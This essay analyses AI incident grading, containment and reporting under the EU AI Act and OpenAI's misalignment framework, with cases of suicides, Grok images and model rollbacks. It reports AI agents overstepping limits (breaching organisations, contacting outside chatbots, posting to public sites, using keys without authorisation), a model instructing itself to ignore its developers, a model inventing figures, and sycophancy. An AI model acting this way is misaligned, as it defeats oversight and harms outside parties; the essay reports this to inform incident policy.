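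For other events, the severity scale runs from negligible (1) through minor, substantial and severe to catastrophic (5). It covers ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy violations and damage to democratic norms. The fourth criterion matters when each incident is too small to reach level 4 alone. Incidents count together if they share a cause and happen close enough in time:

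- about 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset;
- about 60 days for a shared context, such as the same way of using a companion chatbot;
- about 90 days for a behaviour that appears in different models, such as flattery.

If five hospitals using the same model each report a dosing error within 30 days, an assessor would grade the combined harm. A developer can combine reports about its own model, but only a central body with data from several companies could reliably spot the same behaviour across competing models.

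#### Spread and reversibility

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three ways an incident can spread. Many products may depend on the same faulty model, people may copy a harmful capability, or the harm may grow through interactions between users and AI systems. The distinction helps with containment, because correcting a shared model can protect every product that uses it but doesn't stop criminals from using a technique they have already copied.

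Assessors judge an incident's reversibility in four stages: whether somebody can stop the harmful process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the earlier technical state, and whether society can recover. Each stage depends on the one before. If an AI assistant causes overdoses, the technical stages are fairly easy because its developer can switch it off and restore an older version. If someone steals a model's weights, those stages are hard because the developer cannot control the thief's copy and therefore cannot repair it.

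The variable D gives the unrecoverable share of the change at each stage, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). It also appears in a formula for the total damage:

I = (C × N × D) + C_r

C is the baseline cost per affected person or organisation, N is the number affected, and C_r is the cost of reaching a new working state. Suppose a faulty model corrupts records at 40 clinics, at a baseline cost of €50,000 each, and reaching a new working state costs €100,000. The damage is €500,000 if 20% of the change is permanent and €2.1 million if all of it is.

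It may not be clear on the first day which figure is right, so Gomez and colleagues base the initial decision on the highest value of D that the early evidence allows, and revise it later. They do not use the full formula for that decision, which is sensible because a responder is unlikely to have good estimates of C or N so early.

#### How the criteria performed

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. The criteria worked best for a distinct event with an identifiable cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. The criteria also caught a case in which users made thousands of sexualised images with xAI's Grok without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. No immediate trigger applied to that case, but the combined harm was severe.

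Psychological harm was harder to assess. One person's crisis may have many causes, so an assessor can rarely show that it would not have happened without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking whether a pattern of use produces harm at a higher rate than normal, but developers hold most of the data this would require.

The test covered only ten incidents, and the published rules have problems. They exclude no domains, yet the assessors discarded a military targeting case because of a military exclusion. Under criterion 6, confirmed harm of any severity in two countries is enough for escalation. Read literally, that would send a chatbot's minor billing error to an international body if it affected one customer in France and another in Spain. A developer that adapts these criteria should set a minimum level of harm for criterion 6.

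### Grading three invented events

A developer could use a much smaller table for its own incidents. The harm levels below follow the scale that Gomez and colleagues use, but the other columns are invented.

| Grade | Harm | Who leads | Usual first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Little or no discernible effect | Engineer on duty | Record it |
| 2 Minor | Limited and easy to put right | Product safety team | Add a filter |
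| 3 Substantial | Significant enough to need intervention | Incident lead, the same day | Restrict the feature |
| 4 Severe | Serious and possibly lasting | Senior executive, within hours | Roll back or withdraw the model |
| 5 Catastrophic | Widespread and possibly irreversible | Chief executive, who informs the board | Withdraw the model and pause related training |

The team first grades the incident by its harm, then adds one grade if the harm is irreversible and another if it is still spreading, up to a maximum of 5. An incident that meets any of the three immediate triggers starts at grade 4. While facts are missing, the team assumes the worst case that the evidence reasonably allows.

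In an example of an unsafe output, a chatbot tells a man to double his dose of blood-pressure tablets. He spends two nights in hospital and recovers fully, so the harm is grade 3. Engineers repeat his question 200 times and get the same advice four times. The incident rises to grade 4 because other users could receive that advice, then returns to grade 3 once a filter reliably blocks it. Lowering the grade changes how urgently staff work but does not affect any legal duty to report the hospital stay.

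Suppose somebody uses a contractor's stolen password to open the storage that holds the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities. The team can confirm the access from logs, but not whether the intruder copied anything. Nobody has suffered harm, so on harm alone the incident would be grade 1. In the worst reasonable case, the intruder has a copy, which raises the incident to grade 4, and then to grade 5 because nobody can retrieve a copy. If network records later rule out a transfer, the team could lower it to grade 2 and concentrate on how the intruder got the password.

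Suppose testers discover before release that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended industrial software without human help. Nobody has been harmed, the weights are safe and the developer can still shut the model down, so the event is grade 1 in the table. Gomez and colleagues' criteria would probably also exclude it, because no incident was narrowly avoided.

The low grade is a poor guide to what the company should do. Developers usually handle such findings separately, through capability thresholds. OpenAI's highest tier for cyber offence covers a model that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A developer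 therefore needs both incident grades and capability thresholds, and a finding in the top capability tier should reach the same executives as a severe incident.

### Containment options and their costs

The least disruptive containment measures affect one kind of answer or one user, and the most disruptive stop work across the company. Neither the Code nor OpenAI's public framework assigns individual measures to particular staff, so the last two columns show one workable arrangement.

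| Measure | What it stops | Who could order it | What must be true before lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A known type of prompt or answer | Engineer on duty | A permanent fix passes the tests that revealed the fault |
| Account ban | Use by one person or company | Misuse team | An appeal shows that the ban was wrong or the danger has passed |
| Feature restriction | A risky function, such as changing drug orders | Incident lead | Repeated tests show that the function is safe |
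| Rollback | Behaviour introduced by a new version | Head of product, or the incident lead in an emergency | The corrected version passes both the old tests and a new one for this fault |
| Withdrawal | All use through the developer's own service | Executive responsible for the model | A new risk assessment finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| Training pause | Incidents during training, and further gains in capability | Head of research or chief executive | Tests show that the new controls on training work |

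In the hospital case, a filter could block unusually large doses within hours, but it might also block them for the few patients who need them. It would be better to stop the model from changing dose limits while still letting it draft orders. An account ban would remove the assistant from every hospital that uses it, although its maker may have done nothing wrong. Pausing the training of the next model would cost far more and wouldn't protect any patients. The right measure depends on where the harm comes from, so a team shouldn't just try measures in order of cost.

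An AI model is often harder to repair permanently than ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes fix a security flaw by changing a few lines, but correcting a learned behaviour may require more training, which changes weights throughout the model and can alter unrelated behaviour. For example, training the model never to raise dose limits might also make it refuse to fill in ordinary prescriptions. The developer therefore has to repeat its other safety tests before release, and may need a filter or restriction for weeks until the repair is ready.

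A rollback avoids that delay if the older version is still available and doesn't have the same fault. It can disrupt companies that have built products around the newer model, and it may bring back problems that the update fixed.

If the developer has published a model's weights, other people can run copies on their own computers. The developer can release a corrected version and warn users, but cannot force them to switch or delete the old one. It therefore has to do most of the containment before release.

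### Who has the authority to stop and restart a model

Measure 8.1 of the Code asks signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. It separates four tasks:

- overseeing how the company manages risk, normally for the board or one of its committees;
- owning the risk, which includes managing the response to serious incidents;
- supporting and monitoring the people who own it;
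- checking independently that the whole process works.

The person who owns a risk can have a conflict of interest. A head of research or product may be the natural person to manage a response, but also wants to release the model on time. One arrangement that the Code treats as adequate assigns monitoring to a different executive, who does not run the business activities that create the risk. In the hospital case, the head of product could order the rollback, and the second executive could challenge a plan to restore the new version before the tests are complete.

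It makes sense to let fairly junior staff stop a service but to require senior approval to restart it, because a premature restart could hurt another patient, while an unnecessary stop of a few hours usually just costs money. Critical services are an exception, because withdrawing them suddenly can itself cause harm. A hospital, for example, needs another way to order drugs before anyone switches the assistant off.

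OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its models in the EU, with that company's board overseeing systemic risk. A separate American company is responsible for complying with California's law. If engineers in California contain an incident, the Irish company still needs the facts quickly because it has to comply with the EU Code.

### Evidence, notification and recovery

The team should save evidence before it changes the model, or at least at the same time. Someone investigating an ordinary intrusion might copy a disk and the network logs. For the overdose, the team also needs the exact model version, the instructions it received, the settings that control randomness, the tools it could use and the full sequence of its actions. If engineers overwrite the faulty version during a rollback, nobody may be able to determine how often it made the error.

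Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping organisational records, such as design changes, risk assessments and approvals. These might show that a manager gave the assistant permission to change dose limits after the safety tests had finished. The developer may be unable to get some evidence, such as patient records that the hospital holds. Keeping more user data creates privacy risks, so a company should decide in advance what it will store and who may read it.

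Notification starts during the investigation. In the hospital case, the developer should first tell the assistant's maker, which can warn hospitals and switch off the dangerous function. Lawyers then check the legal deadlines for telling the authorities. OpenAI also considers whether it should contact outside parties because of voluntary commitments or for other reasons.

Recovery means returning to normal service without bringing the fault back. The developer could require 600 clean runs on orders that produce an error message, and then restore the function at one hospital, with a pharmacist checking every order. Those runs would show that the error rate is probably below one in 200. That is still far too high for a potentially fatal overdose, so the hospital would also need a dose limit that the model cannot change.

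The last step is a review of why the fault occurred and why nobody found it earlier. In its framework, OpenAI commits to longer-term fixes for root causes but says only that it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". A firmer rule would require a written review of every incident at grade 3 or above, with a named person responsible for each correction. If an incident undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risk, OpenAI must also reassess that risk and update its model report under the Code.

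### Rollbacks and pauses in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is an example of containment after release. By the company's account, it finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday could see that the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem until it could complete a full rollback, which began on Monday and took about a day. Some expert testers had felt before release that something was slightly wrong, but the company's release checks included no specific test for flattery.

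The main pauses of summer 2026 concerned testing and training. Anthropic suspended cyber evaluations from 23 July. A week later it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused, for several weeks, higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

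OpenAI took similar steps after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a July evaluation. On 18 August it said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

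OpenAI stopped a training run in September after an agent contacted an outside chatbot without permission on the 20th. It then paused other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer.

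OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That is better than restarting on a fixed date, but outsiders cannot tell which tests the safeguards must pass. Uncertainty about the trigger makes this harder to work out, because a control that prevents one kind of unauthorised contact may not prevent the other.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

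A developer can contain an incident without anyone outside the company learning what happened. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on a largely abandoned German software wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. It promised rules for disclosing such behaviour.

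OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six reports. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This definition does not require harm, so the framework can cover events far below the threshold of a serious incident.

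Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then examine what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. They assign the case to one of three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
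| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving other organisations | No fixed date |

If the count starts when staff assign the track, a case assigned on Monday 1 March 2027 would become public by 9 March on the fastest track, or by 17 March after a minor investigation. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may issue an early notice before it finishes investigating. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can raise it with senior leadership, but the company makes the final decision.

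Each published report covers what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In one of the first six cases, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own working summaries to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model used access keys without authorisation while looking for earnings figures, then invented the figures when it couldn't find them. In a third, agents put a workbook on a public website despite instructions to use only local files.

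The new targets would make a considerable difference to ordinary cases. One of the incidents occurred in October 2025 and became public 11 months later. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases or include them in a new model's accompanying documents.

The deadlines are weakest for the most serious events. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the larger-investigation track, which has no fixed date. OpenAI could set a deadline for a short notice that an incident has occurred without setting one for the full report. The good reasons for withholding technical details while another company repairs its systems apply less strongly to a short notice.

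The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* noted that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported similar events, months after they happened. OpenAI said the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, and that it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Without such criteria, a company that publishes six cases may have more incidents than one that publishes two, or may just look harder and disclose more. OpenAI cautions that its six reports do not show how often its models misbehave.

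## The view that reports should follow serious harm

Under Article 3(49), a company has nothing to report until somebody has died, fallen seriously ill or suffered one of the other listed harms. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), the software industry's trade association, defended this approach in autumn 2025, during the Commission's consultation on its draft guidance for high-risk systems. In its press release *EU* (2025), BSA asked officials to concentrate on "genuinely serious harms" and leave out routine glitches. Hadrien Valembois, one of its policy managers, warned that if companies had to report every time a model "hiccups", the reporting system would become "noisy, costly, and less capable of spotting the serious incidents".

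BSA's members would have to write the reports, so they have an interest in a short list of reportable incidents. Their argument can still be right, and it is not based only on cost.

### The case for a harm trigger

People outside the AI company usually record serious harm in documents such as death certificates, medical notes and insurance claims for damaged infrastructure. The AI Office can compare these records with the reports it has received and ask why an incident was not reported. It has no similar way to check for a test result that exists only on the company's servers.

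A harm trigger also gives providers fair notice of what they must report, which matters because they risk a fine for failing to do so. Lawyers are much less likely to disagree about whether a patient died than about whether a model's behaviour was alarming. A harm trigger also doesn't require anyone to predict how models will fail. A list of forbidden behaviours written in 2024 might have missed excessive flattery, but a rule about deaths and injuries applies whatever the cause.

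Another reason to wait for serious harm is the number of reports. If a chatbot answers a billion prompts a day and one answer in 100,000 is wrong in a way that could hurt someone, that one product gives 10,000 dangerous answers a day. The company could group them, but officials would still have to decide which group to read first, and actual injury is a reasonable criterion. In its draft guidance, the European Commission similarly describes the focus on serious incidents as a filter against information that requires no action from the authorities.

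Product-safety law also gives this view limited support. The Commission took its examples of serious harm to health from EU guidance on medical devices, but under Article 2(65) of the Medical Device Regulation, a serious incident includes one that "might have led" to a death. The NIS2 Directive likewise covers incidents that are "capable of causing" severe disruption. BSA asked the Commission to align AI reporting with existing laws, but aligning it with these two would widen the duty to include incidents that could have caused serious harm.

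### How the Commission reads the listed harms

Requiring reports after serious harm limits discretion only if people agree on what counts as harm. The Commission's draft guidance gives the most detailed official interpretation, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it applies to Article 55 only by analogy.

The guidance also still seems to be a draft. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice invited comments until 7 November 2025. Later that month, the Commission listed the guidance as still under preparation in the memorandum to its Omnibus proposal. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* repeats a Commission promise to develop it during 2026. At the end of May 2026, the consultation page still offered only the draft, and no final version seems to have followed by mid-October.

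The European Commission's description of serious harm to health covers hospital stays, life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, and medical treatment to prevent such illness or impairment. A patient who receives an antidote in time could therefore count as seriously harmed. A psychological illness is serious if it keeps someone from significant activities, including day-to-day functioning. A chatbot user who stops working because of a delusion might meet that test without entering a hospital.

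A disruption to critical infrastructure is serious if, for example, it threatens lives or destroys key infrastructure. It is irreversible if it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure or replacing specialised equipment that is not readily available. In this area alone, the Commission expects an initial report within two days even if the company is not yet sure that the damage is irreversible and therefore qualifies.

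The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks, objected that the Commission limits reporting of fundamental rights infringements to those "on a large scale" without giving a number, although the test for property damage has a 5% threshold. AFME's *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also notes that other passages seem to include single cases. For example, one of the Commission's examples of indirect harm is a person who loses a loan because a system wrongly flagged them as unreliable.

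The draft's causation test, which lawyers call "but-for", is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would probably have occurred anyway. AFME found the combination of "likely to be causal" and "indirect" confusing without quantitative criteria. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also reported broad industry criticism of undefined or vague terms in the definition.

The claim that tying reports to serious harm limits a company's discretion is therefore strong for deaths and destroyed equipment, but much weaker for fundamental rights, where the company has to judge the scale of the infringement as well as its cause.

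### When an unsafe output becomes a serious incident

An unsafe output is an answer, image or action from a model that could hurt someone, such as a chatbot's wrong advice to stop taking a heart medicine. Suppose 1,000 people receive that advice. Most ignore it, nine stop without ill effect, and one stops and has a heart attack. If only serious harm triggers a report, the company reports only the heart attack. But it has to explain the bad advice in its root cause analysis, and the correction protects everyone who might have asked the same question.

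If the company finds the bad advice in its logs and corrects it before anyone falls ill, it has nothing to report. This rewards companies for fixing faults quickly, but it also means the AI Office never learns of a fault that another developer's model may share.

### A suicide after conversations with ChatGPT

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents are suing OpenAI in San Francisco. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death over three months. They say that on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. No court has ruled on these allegations.

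The relevant harm is the death of a person, under Article 3(49)(a). The Code sets a ten-day deadline for the death of a single person, so a signatory could not argue for long that Article 55 concerns only risks on a much larger scale. A company might base that argument on the Act's wording. The academic paper *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* observes that the Act describes systemic risks in the plural, as "major accidents" for instance, while the definition of a serious incident refers to one person's health. Article 3(49) also does not require the harm to happen in the EU. On its wording, a death in Lebanon counts if the model is also on the Union market, although the Commission might prefer a narrower reading.

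Causation is harder to establish. The family says that police found no history of mental illness or family conflict, and that investigators identified prolonged AI-generated philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. If that is accurate, it is good evidence that the model was involved, but the death might still have happened without those discussions. Chat logs showing what the model wrote can't establish what the boy would have done without it.

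OpenAI's defence in an earlier case raises a different obstacle. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued the company in 2025 over his suicide. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied the allegations and blamed, among other things, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The draft guidance is similarly limited to intended uses and foreseeable misuse, but this should rarely excuse the maker of a general chatbot from reporting, since the company can foresee that some distressed teenagers will confide in the chatbot. A company denying causation in court will still be reluctant to tell a regulator that it suspects a causal link.

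The deadline could vary by months depending on when OpenAI became aware of the incident. On 30 March nobody had died, so there was no serious incident to report even if OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the conversation. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the family, announced the suit on 16 October. If OpenAI first learned of the death that day, and the complaint gave it reason to suspect a causal link, a report would be due by 26 October, 187 days after the death. If the parents had written to the company in May with the same evidence, the report would have been due within ten days of their letter.

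Physical evidence can make causation easier to assess. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, reportedly died on 12 February 2026 after she stopped taking her seizure medicine. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that ChatGPT wrote the 25-day plan she followed. They also allege in their complaint that the drug level in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum, and that the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. An investigator could compare the plan with the drug level and her medical history. People with epilepsy can also die suddenly while taking their medicine, so the evidence could at best show that stopping it probably caused her death. These allegations are also unproven, but a company can assess a drug level more definitely than a change in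 someone's state of mind.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Causation is simpler for the non-consensual sexualised images that users made with xAI's Grok in early 2026, because the images are the model's output and the harm does not depend on a later decision by a doctor or patient.

The most relevant harm is the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Turning an identifiable person's photograph into a sexual picture and publishing it probably breaches EU data protection law, and thousands of pictures should satisfy any sensible reading of "large scale". Article 3(49)(c) does not specify who must commit the infringement, so breaches by users may be enough. Some victims may also have suffered psychological illness serious enough to fall under Article 3(49)(a).

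The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the amended Act prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. The prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, and a similar episode after that date could infringe the AI Act itself.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, so it may not apply when a chatbot passes image requests to a separate model. A company that deliberately allowed such pictures could also argue that its system had not malfunctioned because it worked as intended. This second argument is weak, because Article 3(49) covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, and it would be perverse to excuse a company because it chose to have no safeguard.

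xAI's awareness should be easy to establish, because Grok posted many of the images publicly on X, a social network in the same corporate group, and the press soon covered them. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, which allows 15 days to report this kind of harm. That is a long time for a harm that spreads so fast. At a tenth of the peak rate of 6,700 images an hour, users would make about 240,000 more before the report was due.

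### Harms too small to see in a single case

Some harms are large in total, but each case is too small to report. AFME describes a bank that recruits with a system built on another company's general-purpose model. An update to the model introduces a bias, and the system starts to mark down candidates from one group.

If the system's recommendation rate for that group fell from 20% to 18%, a bank with 300 such applicants a year would expect to see 54 recommended for interview rather than 60, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 500 such employers using the same model, about 3,000 fewer applicants would be recommended. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference, but only someone who could combine the employers' results would notice it.

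The model's provider may be best placed to find the pattern, if it has access to the data. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that analysis of how people use a model can be part of monitoring under Measure 3.5 of the Code. A provider that finds the pattern would know of a large-scale infringement and would have to report it. This answers part of the objection, because a harm trigger doesn't require a company to look at each case in isolation.

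Pooled cases can show that a chatbot caused some illnesses without showing which ones. Suppose heavy users of a chatbot develop a serious psychological illness at 1.5 times the rate of otherwise similar people. If the comparison is fair, the chatbot caused (1.5 − 1) / 1.5, or one third, of the illnesses among heavy users, which is about 100 out of 300. But each patient would more likely than not have become ill anyway, so a strict but-for test would exclude all 300. The Code's standard of "reasonable likelihood" may be low enough to include them, and a provider should apply it to the group as well as to each patient.

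Other diffuse harms are not on the list, so better monitoring would not make them reportable. For example, chatbots could gradually make people's political opinions more alike without anyone becoming ill or any company breaking a law.

### Harms from several interacting systems

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance assumes each incident involves one system, one failure and one cause. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another in ways that raised prices, without any agreement between the sellers. It also cites the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. In such cases, each system may work as its maker intended.

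The but-for test can identify more than one cause. If a faulty AI medical assistant recommends an overdose and a second system wrongly approves it, removing either fault would have protected the patient. Both faults are therefore causes, and both providers can report.

The test fails when there are more causes than were needed to produce the harm. Suppose ten trading agents, built on ten different models, sell the same share at once, and sales by any seven would have caused a crash. Without any one agent, the other nine would still have caused it, so none of the ten counts as a cause and nobody has to report. The words "in its concrete form" might solve this, because nine sellers would have produced a slightly different crash, but on that reading almost every seller in the market is a cause.

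Legal theorists have a better test for this problem. They ask whether something was a necessary part of at least one set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each agent meets this test because it belongs to a group of seven that was enough to cause the harm but would not have been enough without it. The Commission could adopt the test in its final guidance without changing the Act. If each company knew enough to suspect that its model was involved, the AI Office would then receive ten partial accounts and could put them together.

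The historical examples do not show how often this will happen with the models that Article 55 covers, because neither the fuel algorithms nor the trading systems of 2010 were general-purpose AI. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite a more recent example, the hacking campaign that used Claude, in which the attackers divided the work into tasks that looked innocent on their own. But all of those tasks went to one company's models, so that company could assess them together. The difficulty was in recognising the pattern, and there was no need to assign responsibility among several developers.

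They also objected that users, academics and civil society had no structured way to report incidents. The AI Office now has three channels. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the general complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55 and does not accept anonymous complaints. The other two are only for insiders and for companies that build on the model. A bereaved parent who thinks a developer failed to report a death under Article 55 therefore has no formal way to complain about it.

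### Reports that come after the damage

The Commission's first stated aim for Article 73 is an early warning system, and BSA says it also supports early warnings. If reports are required only after someone has died, they come too late to protect that person. Defenders of such a rule can reply that the same model serves millions of other people, whom the report may still protect. In the hospital example, a report about one overdose could lead the developer to restrict the faulty function everywhere within days.

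An earlier report would not always have helped the first victim. If OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Habib conversation on 30 March, officials in Brussels could hardly have reached a family in Lebanon in time. A safeguard in ChatGPT that alerted a parent might have. The AI Office could have used figures on the total number of such conversations and how often the safeguards failed, and it could have asked for them before anyone died.

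The reply also works only if there is time to act between the first harm and the next. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the infection could reach several countries before the first patient died and anyone connected the death to the model. The provider would then have another ten days to report it.

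## The view that unauthorised conduct and security breaches should be reported without waiting for harm

Supporters of a conduct trigger would require developers to report theft of model weights, break-ins to their systems, and cases where a model acts outside its permissions, whether or not anyone is hurt. If someone copied the weights of a model that could help design a virus, the developer might know about the theft months before anyone fell ill. Under Article 3(49), it would probably have nothing to report until then.

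### Why report before the harm is known

A developer is usually the first to know about a breach of its own systems, but may be the last to learn of harm elsewhere, such as an overdose on a hospital ward. Suppose it discovers on 1 March 2027 that a thief has copied a model's weights. In November somebody uses the copy to wreck a water plant's control equipment, and on 20 November investigators tell the developer that its model was involved. A report on the damage is due by 22 November. If the theft alone had started a five-day deadline, the AI Office would have heard by 6 March, 261 days earlier, and could have asked what the model could do and warned the utilities most at risk. If the investigators never link the attack to the stolen copy, a rule triggered only by harm would not lead to a report.

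Another reason to report quickly is that evidence can disappear. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 23 experts on security incidents involving AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. It points out that the text an attacker plants in front of an agent may exist only briefly and leave no trace once the task ends. The AI Act's logging rules set a minimum retention period of six months, which could run out before anyone notices an attack that builds up slowly.

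The current debate is mostly about companies that delayed reporting. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, recount that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. A fixed deadline running from the discovery of the breach would have stopped both companies from choosing how long to wait. But a report to a regulator in Brussels doesn't warn the organisation whose computers the agent entered, so the Australian case would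 also have required a separate duty to notify that organisation.

Developers already treat these events as a distinct category when they share information with one another. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. One of the agreement's three categories is unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them. How companies use the agreement is unclear. In 2025 the institute also found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at any of these four companies or at xAI. The agreement is decent evidence that engineers can recognise a breach, but it provides little evidence about whether their companies would report one to an authority that can fine them.

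### Two readings of the EU rules

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches is hard to reconcile with Article 3(49) of the Act, which prevails over the Code and doesn't list such breaches in its definition of a serious incident.

On the narrow reading, a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four harms in the Act. Article 55 covers only serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines with a closed list. Pustozerova and colleagues read the definition this way when they discuss the parallel duty in Article 73, which they say a compromised system does not trigger unless harm results. The separate five-day deadline for breaches would still have some use. If a cyberattack infringed people's data-protection rights on a large scale, it would shorten the normal 15-day deadline for that harm to five days.

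On the broad reading, signatories report a serious breach even if it causes no harm. Measure 9.3 lists breaches as an outcome in their own right, alongside death and the other harms. It expressly includes the exfiltration of weights, which seldom causes any of the four harms by itself. The Code's recitals also support this reading. Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories should interpret the safety chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. Under Commission guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, although Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding.

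Officials talk as if the broad reading were settled. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that companies always have to report to the AI Office if there is an incident, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She was speaking about agents that had escaped test environments and did not mention the four harms.

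The broad reading fits what signatories promised, because under the narrow one the words about exfiltration would hardly ever apply, but it fits the Act poorly. A voluntary code and non-binding guidance cannot add a fifth item to a list that the Parliament and the Council adopted, and Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act, not for breaking the Code. A signatory that fails to report stolen weights therefore breaks a commitment and weakens its claim to comply through the Code, but the Commission would struggle to fine it for that failure alone. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said in September that the law was not entirely clear about how severe an incident had to be, and suggested that OpenAI might be applying a fairly restrictive interpretation.

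It is also disputed whether the Act covers breaches during testing, where agents have caused most of the recent trouble. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagrees. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports him as saying that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, with cyberattacks as an example. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Regnier's condition is close to a conduct trigger, since a loss of control can affect the market without injuring anyone. But he was describing when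 the Commission can enforce the Act, which doesn't settle what a company has to report.

### How a breach can meet the Act's definition

Even on the narrow reading, some breaches are serious incidents because of what happens during them or afterwards.

Damage to property is the most obvious case. If an agent erases the software of a factory's controllers so thoroughly that the owner has to replace them, the harm is probably serious because the controllers no longer serve their purpose. Copying a model's weights is harder to classify as serious harm, because the developer still has a working model and never paid a purchase price against which anyone could measure the 5% loss in the Commission's draft guidance. The developer could argue that the theft destroyed much of the weights' commercial value, but little in the guidance supports that argument.

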